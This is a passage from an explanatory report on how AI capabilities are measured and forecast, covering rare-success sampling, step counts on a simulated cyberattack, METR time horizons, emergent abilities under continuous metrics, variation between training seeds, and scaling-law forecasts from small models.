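With r = 2 and K = 4,000, the estimate is 0.0005, or one success in 2,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts would find no success about 95% of the time. If a larger model reaches two successes after 400 attempts, its estimated rate is ten times as high, but the 100-attempt test could easily miss this improvement.

The formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate under which the observed K is most probable. This estimate is rough for a single item, since two passes in 4,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.14%, at 95% confidence. It is also too high on average. When successes are rare and the tester stops at the second one, r/K averages about twice the true rate, because a lucky early stop raises the average more than a late one lowers it. Averaging over many items reduces the scatter but not this bias. A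 larger r reduces both but requires more samples. Hu and colleagues chose r = 1 or 2 to save computing time, and gave up on an item after 100,000 samples, or 10,000 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests.

Researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. On one hard HumanEval problem, the three smallest models in one series never succeeded. The success rate then rose from 0.06% at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.8% at 1.5 billion. A single attempt per model would nearly always have missed this thirteenfold improvement.

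Hu and colleagues assumed that the success rate on each problem follows exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For problems that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer. They forecast that the 2.4-billion-parameter code model would succeed on 5.987% of its HumanEval attempts, and it succeeded on 5.990%.

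An error that small must be partly luck, because in the second series the same method overshot by about 3% on HumanEval, 2% on questions about dates and 19% on guessing films from emoji. The forecast model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the fit. Still, the results show that success rates far below 1% can help predict how the next model will perform.

PassUntil fails on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so it reaches two passes after about eight samples regardless of its ability, and the lucky guesses hide small gains. Free-text tasks can have the same problem. The emoji test accepted any reply that contained the film's title, and models of all sizes did about equally well on titles that are common words, such as "It". Hu and colleagues had to remove 9 of the 50 items.

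The method needs no access to probabilities, but it needs samples that take little compute and an automatic way to check them. At a success rate of one in 100,000, one success takes 100,000 samples on average. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts is also of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt succeeded.

### Steps completed in a long task

Sampling on that scale is impractical when one attempt can use millions of tokens. For long tasks, testers can count how many steps a model completes before it gets stuck. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

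In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a cyberattack. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

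The average is 22 steps because three of the ten attempts completed all 32, while the seven that failed averaged roughly 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. There may be a difficult stretch just past the halfway point, after which a model tends to reach the end. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but if so, getting past that stretch would matter much more than improving from 16 steps to 18.

A hard step can also keep a test from measuring the skills needed after it. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second simulation, which is built around industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so we learn little from the failure about its skill with industrial equipment.

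Step counts depend on how long the model is allowed to keep trying. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still completing more steps at that limit. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the same models would probably complete fewer steps in a well-defended network.

The strongest models have already reached the upper limit of this measure. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the second simulation.

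### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades models by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks, which sets a length for each in human working time. The model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve of success against task length, which one can write as

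$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It refers to the difficulty of the tasks, since models usually work much faster than people.

Each task is still pass or fail, but the measure is graded because the tasks range from very short to very long. A model can improve from a horizon of 4 minutes to one of 40 while still failing every 8-hour task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

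A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success can consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. On an earlier version of METR's test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

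To locate the horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and these became scarce as models improved. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee notes that even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR has since tried to raise this ceiling. Its November 2026 update adds tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information and puts the leading models' new horizon at about a working week.

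### When partial credit misses the skill

Partial credit is good evidence of a skill only if it rises along with the rate of complete success. Hu and colleagues checked this on problems for which they had both a success rate and the loss on the correct answer. The two were only loosely related for individual problems, and the relationship varied so much between tasks that they had to fit it separately for each. The same improvement in loss may therefore go with a large gain in success on one task and a small gain on another.

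How much partial success matters also depends on the task. An intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have done serious damage, so AISI's step count is informative about risk even when no attack is completed. A similarity score for a failed bug fix is not informative in the same way, because a program with one remaining fault may be useless.

Some work has no agreed pass mark. For such cases, METR has tried measuring how much a model improves something for a given amount of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but closer checking showed that their gains were random noise. With any measure fine enough to detect small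 improvements, testers can mistake random variation for progress unless they repeat the measurement.

Time horizons may not carry over to work that a computer can't grade. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

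OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. The rate varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate what models can do in real research.

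The comparison is inexact because METR's times come from people new to a project, who need longer than OpenAI's own researchers would. This difference narrows the gap between a few hours and a working week by an unknown amount. OpenAI's figures confirm that models are improving on longer tasks, but a horizon measured on self-contained software problems can't be read as the length of research job a model can take over.

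## Do some skills still appear abruptly under continuous measures?

Some reported jumps do not become gradual slopes when testers switch to a continuous measure, so scoring alone cannot explain all of them. Between 2024 and 2026, four groups of researchers scored models by probability or loss and still described skills that stayed at chance before starting to improve, or that appeared suddenly in the middle of training. The groups define an abrupt change differently and give different explanations for it.

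### Plotting skills against loss

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University thought that skills should not be plotted against model size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained 31 models of one design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They trained the other 28, which had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each.

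On twelve benchmarks, models with the same pre-training loss scored about the same, whatever their size. A small model trained for a long time matched a larger one trained for a short time. When plotted against training compute instead, the scores of the three long runs followed a different curve for each model size on most tasks.

Loss has an advantage here because it reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of text, and total compute doesn't show how the developer divided it between parameters and data. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same compute but differed greatly in size and training data.

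Pre-training loss predicted test scores well, even though it is an average over all the training text. Most of that text has nothing to do with any particular test, and a model can predict some kinds of document much better than others. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99.

Eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school-level word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

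A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Setting this equal to the threshold loss η and solving for N gives the smallest model that shows the skill:

$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

The constants depend on the amount and kind of training text, so a different training set gives a different critical size. If the floor L∞ lies above η, no model of any size trained on that text will reach the threshold. Shrinking the gap η − L∞ by just a tenth raises the critical size by about 40% if α is 0.3, and almost triples it if α is 0.1. This sensitivity may partly explain why model families that differ only moderately in data can need such different parameter counts to reach the threshold.

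The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the number of models suggests. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four late tasks, so the figure of 2.2 rests on checkpoints from the three long runs. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on these tasks starts to improve late, but it then climbs gradually rather than jumping.

### The bend under continuous measures

MMLU and C-Eval have four options per question, and accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. To see whether this cutoff caused the flat stretch, the researchers rescored the checkpoints by the probability they assigned to the right option. This score also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

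The Brier score, by contrast, also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task. A model that always answers A with complete certainty is right a quarter of the time and gets an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned to connect questions with their answers, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 only shows that a model has stopped being confident without reason. On both exams, the Brier score dropped below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

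Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, in which jumps had vanished under the Brier score. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 on a two-option task and 0.16 on a five-option one. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smooth curves would mostly show smaller models approaching equal probabilities. This argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues computed the score, but continuous scores still need to be compared with a chance level, just as accuracy does.

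The cutoff therefore does not explain the flat stretch for MMLU and C-Eval. The evidence against the scoring explanation is weaker for the two sets of word problems, because the researchers scored them only by exact match and a model reaches each answer through several written steps. The scoring explanation predicts a long flat start on such tasks.

### Why 2.2 is not a universal number

Loss is an average per token, and developers' tokenizers split text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, e^(−1000). The first model's tokenizer splits it into 500 tokens, for a loss of 2.0, and the second's splits it into 400, for a loss of 2.5. The first model appears to be past the threshold and the second well short of it, although they predict the passage equally well.

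Loss also depends on the training text. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model trained on a lot of it can have a low loss without being very capable. The figure of 2.2 is for one mixture of training text, with four English tokens for every Chinese one, and a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models from different developers by measuring their loss on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

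Within other model families, models with equal loss also seem to get equal scores. The researchers took figures for four of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, from published plots, and most points fell on a single curve. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model early in its training, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, also fitted the pattern. The researchers could not confirm the late start in either family, because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA had no public checkpoints or suitable curves.

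### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average score can stay flat as models grow while scores on some questions rise and scores on others fall. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks where improvement starts only at larger scales. They scored each question by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability a model gives the correct option, divided by the total probability it gives all the options. Higher scores are better, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.56.

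They then sorted the questions by difficulty, measured as each question's average score among models trained with less compute than the point where accuracy on the task took off. They picked this point by eye for each task, and for MMLU it was about 3×10²² FLOP. As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. Averaged over all questions, the two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the point where accuracy took off.

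On two of the MMLU questions that Wu and Lo print, the trends across model sizes cancel almost exactly. One question asks which structure is part of the small intestine, and the other asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface. The table gives the share of probability that three Pythia models, all well below the take-off point, put on the right answer.

| Right answer | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
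|---|---|---|---|
| Ileum (easy group) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| None of these (hard group) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Average of the two | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn something that misleads them. Their example is a question about where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right answer 18% on average, and the option that would be right without the negation 29%. But they also gave 29% to an option that would be wrong with or without the negation, so the example is not very convincing.

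They compare performance on the easy questions to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises as the network becomes large enough to memorise noise, and falls again as it grows further. The comparison is doubtful for language models because, according to Du and colleagues, they usually underfit their training text rather than memorise its noise.

Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the questions. If small models guess, they will get some questions right by luck, and sorting by those same models' scores puts these questions in the easy group and the ones they guessed wrong in the hard group. Larger models that don't share those guesses will then seem to get worse on easy questions and better on hard ones.

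In all twelve printed examples, the shares that the smallest Pythia model gives to different options are either equal or differ by a factor of about e (2.7) or e² (7.4). A model's confidence would be unlikely to vary in such regular steps. The 16-bit arithmetic that Wu and Lo used probably rounded the underlying values to whole numbers. If so, some of the apparent confidence is rounding error. It is unclear how many of the 56 models this affects.

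Chance sorting probably isn't the whole explanation, because three tasks that improve steadily with scale did not show the opposing trends. The results also depend on the measure. When Wu and Lo used the plain probability of the right answer instead of its share of the total probability across the options, the early declines and the sharp rise in the overall score disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian-language tasks, but the late, sharp rise remained on MMLU.

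### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to forecast the take-off from models below it. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has five steps:

1. Sort the questions into an easy, a medium and a hard group, using only models below the take-off point.
2. Fit a curve of score against the logarithm of compute for the easy group (a fifth-degree polynomial) and another for the hard group (a quadratic).
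3. Extend both curves to higher compute and average them. The medium group is left out, on the assumption that it lies between the other two.
4. Fit a straight line that converts this score into accuracy, again using only the smaller models.
5. Shift the forecast up or down so that its average matches the smaller models' true average accuracy.

The paper compared Slice-and-Sandwich's forecasts with the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve directly to accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, both methods gave decent forecasts, but the S-curve missed the acceleration. On a BIG-Bench task about analogies, the S-curve was flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise but somewhat overestimated it. These comparisons are based on plots, without error figures.

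The forecasts relied partly on knowing the results in advance. Wu and Lo looked at the whole curve to find the take-off point and decide which models lay below it. They also chose the polynomials expecting both groups to improve eventually. A quadratic fitted to a U-shaped trend must eventually rise, whether or not the models improve. Higher-degree polynomials gave poor forecasts. On MMLU, the fifth-degree version also failed when the researchers used only models below about 2×10²² FLOP instead of 3×10²². Sorting by difficulty can therefore reveal useful information, but a forecaster who didn't already expect a rise would have trouble choosing the right curve.

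### Runs that differ only in their seed

All these curves are based on the assumption that a model of a given size has one definite level of skill. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard questioned that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025 and revised in February 2026. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on addition and counting, using 200 random seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

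At many sizes, the runs split into two groups. Some handled the longer problems well and others failed, although they had the same design and training data. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result, however, switched suddenly from failure to success. The overall average follows

$$\text{mean accuracy} = s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_0,$$

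where s is the share of successful runs, and m₁ and m₀ are the average accuracies of the successful and the failed runs. It can rise smoothly even if hardly any single run is halfway.

A scaling curve made from one run per size hides this. For example, runs at five increasing sizes might succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. A developer who trains one model of each size would have a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of four places, and a 41% chance of seeing success appear and then disappear at a larger size. Neither curve would show the steady rise in the odds. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

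To check that exact match had not created the two groups, Zhao, Qin and colleagues also scored the runs by loss. They took the loss of the worst token in each answer and averaged it over the test:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i \ell(x_i).$$

One wrong digit in forty spoils the answer but barely changes its average loss, so the loss on the worst token matters. Worst-token loss has no cutoff, and the runs still fell into clusters.

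Success also required a minimum size. On the counting task, single-layer models never managed the longer sequences at any width tested, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. On addition, successes appeared quite suddenly once models had two attention heads per layer or three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

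On the counting task, average accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the researchers widened the networks. The accuracy of the successful runs kept improving, so the dip came only from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded. A decline with scale, like those that Wu and Lo report, therefore doesn't have to mean that larger models have learned something misleading.

### The Qwen2.5 and grammar experiments

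Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset each model's last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

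With 5% practice questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above chance (25%). With more than 20%, they all scored around chance or better. The split also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU answers, but not in their ordinary training loss. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The larger model reached chance or better in every run at 10%.

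Every model in these runs kept most of what the original Qwen2.5 had learned, so the experiment measures how reliably a damaged model regains a skill. Results could vary more or less between models trained from scratch. The skill was modest too, since the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the answer format. A score near zero on a four-option test means the model wasn't answering with one of the options at all. The comparison between sizes is also flawed, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

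Zhao, Qin and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a grammar experiment by training their models from scratch. The models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "doesn't". The training questions fitted both the correct rule and the first-auxiliary rule. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, models with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, and some scored zero because they had consistently learned the first-auxiliary rule.

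### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

None of this explains what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They had ten complete training runs per size, each with a different seed and 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

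In their main test, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string with its last token missing, and the model must supply it. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times. In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers saw similar jumps when models had to complete a word that had occurred earlier, continue a numbered list, or choose the correct name from two.

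The researchers suspected that attention was behind the jump. For each token, an attention head calculates weights that determine how much information to take from that token and each earlier one. The head's output is SV, where S is the table of these weights and V holds the information from each token. To repeat a string, one head has to find the preceding token and another has to find what followed it the first time. The heads that the researchers picked out spread their weights fairly evenly before the jump and concentrated them on the right tokens afterwards.

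A change that coincides with a jump may not have caused it, so Baherwani and colleagues ran a patching test. They gave the prompt to the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded each head's attention weights, S′. They then gave it to the checkpoint just before the jump and replaced one head's attention weights with the later ones, so that the head's output became S′V, with V and everything else coming from the earlier model. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the swap raised the probability of the right token. They had excluded heads whose attention merely shifted towards the first token, which is common in these networks. Swapping the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

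So the earlier model could already do nearly everything the task needed, except attend to the right parts of the input. This is much better evidence than a correlation in time, but the researchers selected the 16 heads for their effect on one prompt and then used the same prompt to demonstrate that effect. A check with several prompts partly addresses this concern. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of top heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

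Small artificial tasks supported the explanation. In one, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits, and the loss stayed level for long periods before dropping suddenly each time the network found the right inputs for another output. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged its attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. The right pattern was harder to find with longer inputs and easier to find with more attention heads, perhaps because each head gives the network another chance to find it. That would help explain why larger models tend to learn such skills sooner.

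### Where the findings agree and conflict

The two studies with many seeds are consistent with each other. Whether a model has a skill at the end of training depends partly on luck, and Baherwani and colleagues show that luck also affects when the model learns it. Larger models are more likely to learn a skill, and they learn it earlier. The work by Baherwani and colleagues also suggests how loss can fall smoothly while skills appear suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small patterns at different moments, each one contributes too little to the average loss to cause a visible drop.

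Averaging over the questions in a benchmark can similarly smooth out jumps. Baherwani and colleagues found that within a single run, the jump came at different times for different prompts of the same task. Averaged over thousands of questions, such jumps would look like a gradual climb, which matches how MMLU scores rise once loss falls below 2.2. Averaging doesn't explain why the climb starts so late. Learning to answer with an option letter could be part of the reason for MMLU and C-Eval, but GSM8K has no options, and scores on RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, which is plausible but doesn't explain what the models learn when scores begin to climb.

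Their claim that models with equal loss get equal scores is harder to reconcile with the Harvard results, in which runs with similar training loss scored very differently on MMLU. However, the two experiments differ greatly. Du and colleagues trained complete models on trillions of tokens, but only once per setting, so they couldn't measure how much repeated runs vary. Still, three models of very different sizes rose above chance at about the same loss, which would be surprising if the timing were mostly luck. Random variation may matter more for a single narrow skill, such as using the right answer format, than for an average over 57 subjects.

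How much of a sudden jump can be explained by scoring depends on the measure as well as the task. Probability is continuous, but it can also exaggerate a jump. If the log-probability of a token rises in equal steps from −7 to −1, the probability goes from 0.1% to 37%, and more than half of that rise comes in the last step. Baherwani and colleagues plotted probabilities, and their checkpoints were about two billion tokens apart, so an apparent jump between neighbouring checkpoints could be a fairly steady climb. The patching test doesn't depend on how quickly the change happened.

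The split between seeds is harder to explain as an effect of scoring. Changing the scale of a measure can make the gap between two groups of runs look wider or narrower, but it can't turn successes and failures into one group. Scoring remains a good explanation of why GPT-3's smaller models seemed unable to do any long sums, since larger tests found occasional correct answers. But it doesn't explain why only one of two models with the same size, data and scoring can do the task.

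How often this happens in large models is unknown. Among comparisons where every run was trained from scratch, the largest models that any of the four groups compared across seeds were the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, and the skills tested at that size were as simple as repeating a string.

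## How well do small models predict what larger ones can do?

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train a few small models by the same recipe and extend the trend in their scores. The developer can use accuracy for this if the small models already beat chance on the task. When they all score at about chance, accuracy is practically the same at every size, and the developer has to look for a trend in another measure, such as the probability the models assign to the right answer. Most of the successful forecasts published so far are for skills that the small models already had to some degree.

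### The model ladder

A model ladder is a series of models that share a recipe and differ in scale. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used one to forecast how two openly released OLMo 2 models would score on eight multiple-choice tests. One model had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens.

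The ladder had four model sizes: 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 models. Training all 16 took 5.2×10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two targets. The forecast had to extrapolate to targets that used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest single run on the ladder.

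The method has two steps. It first predicts the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

It then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b.$$

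The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test, with k negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. Accuracy stays near its floor b while the loss is far above L₀, then climbs as the loss drops past L₀. To fit this curve, Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder, plus an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

One study used parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) instead of total compute, because total compute doesn't show the balance between the two. It also tested predicting accuracy from N and D in a single step, but those forecasts missed by more than 30 percentage points on average.

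The table gives the errors as a percentage of the true value. The first two columns of figures show each step on its own for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Loss forecast, 7B | Accuracy from the true loss, 7B | Full forecast, 7B | Full forecast, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
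| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four tests, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models. Over all eight, the average error was about 4 points, which is a good result for 1% of the compute. But a small final error doesn't always mean that both steps were accurate. On Social IQa, each step was off by more than 4% and the errors partly cancelled, while on ARC-Challenge the errors added up.

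An error in the predicted loss matters more in the steep middle of the S-curve than near its ends. Suppose accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, with k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8. If the true loss is 0.80, predicting a loss 5% too low raises the predicted accuracy from 62.5% to 69.9%. If the true loss is 1.20, the same error raises it only from 26.3% to 27.4%.

Some of the bad forecasts could have been expected. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. The conversion from loss to accuracy tended to have a larger error for the 7-billion-parameter target on tests where the loss varied more (a correlation of 0.82 over ten tests). They had excluded two of those ten tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, from the main experiment for being noisy, so the eight tests in the table are a somewhat favourable selection.

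The choice of loss also affects prediction error. When the researchers replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller target fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, while the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. A developer who had not yet trained the target would have had trouble knowing which loss to use.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. The group, based at Apple, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

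$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

If ten times the compute halves −log Q, where Q is accuracy, then each tenfold increase replaces the accuracy with its square root. Starting from a model at 10%, successive tenfold increases would give 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%, while a tenth of the compute would give 1% and a hundredth would give 0.01%. Accuracy therefore stays near zero over a long range and then rises steeply, even though the formula contains no threshold.

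Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation implies the same formula for exact match. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability Q = p^L. Then −log Q is L times the loss per token, so it follows a power law whenever the loss does. This derivation doesn't cover multiple-choice tests, and Krajewski and colleagues say they cannot explain why the formula fits.

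In one study, researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the forecasts, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted a formula to runs of 3×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the benchmark scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the math word problems of GSM8K.

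Krajewski and colleagues also tried two versions of the two-step forecast on their own models. These missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct fit in the same comparison. They blame errors compounding from one step to the next, and write that the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better but still forecast worse. On average, though, the two-step curves fitted the smaller models less well, with an R² of 0.94 and 0.97 against 0.99 for the direct fit. A poorly chosen curve may therefore explain part of the difference in forecast error.

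It may seem odd that a one-step forecast was hopeless for Bhagia and colleagues and better than two steps at Apple. The forecasts at Apple covered a much shorter distance, though, 6.7 times the compute instead of 80 to 200 times, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model had some 570 tokens per parameter, far outside the ladder's range. When Krajewski and colleagues let the ratio vary, they had to go back to separate terms for parameters and data,

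$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

and the error on the runs they had held back was 1.8 points. The direct fit looks like the simpler choice for a developer who can afford test runs fairly close to the target. Nobody has shown that it works from a ladder costing 1%.

Forecasts across larger gaps in compute have occasionally succeeded. Krajewski and colleagues mention that in 2023 OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval programming problems by extending a power law from models with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI noted at the time that larger models could do worse on individual problems even where the average improved smoothly.

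### Forecasts from public models

A ladder requires access to the recipe and money for 16 training runs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) needed neither for their observational scaling laws, which rely on benchmark scores of models that other developers have already released. As Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the approach, it infers an underlying variable from those scores and puts it where the ladder has its task loss. One can write a simple version as

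$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{Acc} = \sigma(\beta S + \gamma),$$

where S is the inferred capability, σ is an S-shaped function, and θ and ν differ between model families f.

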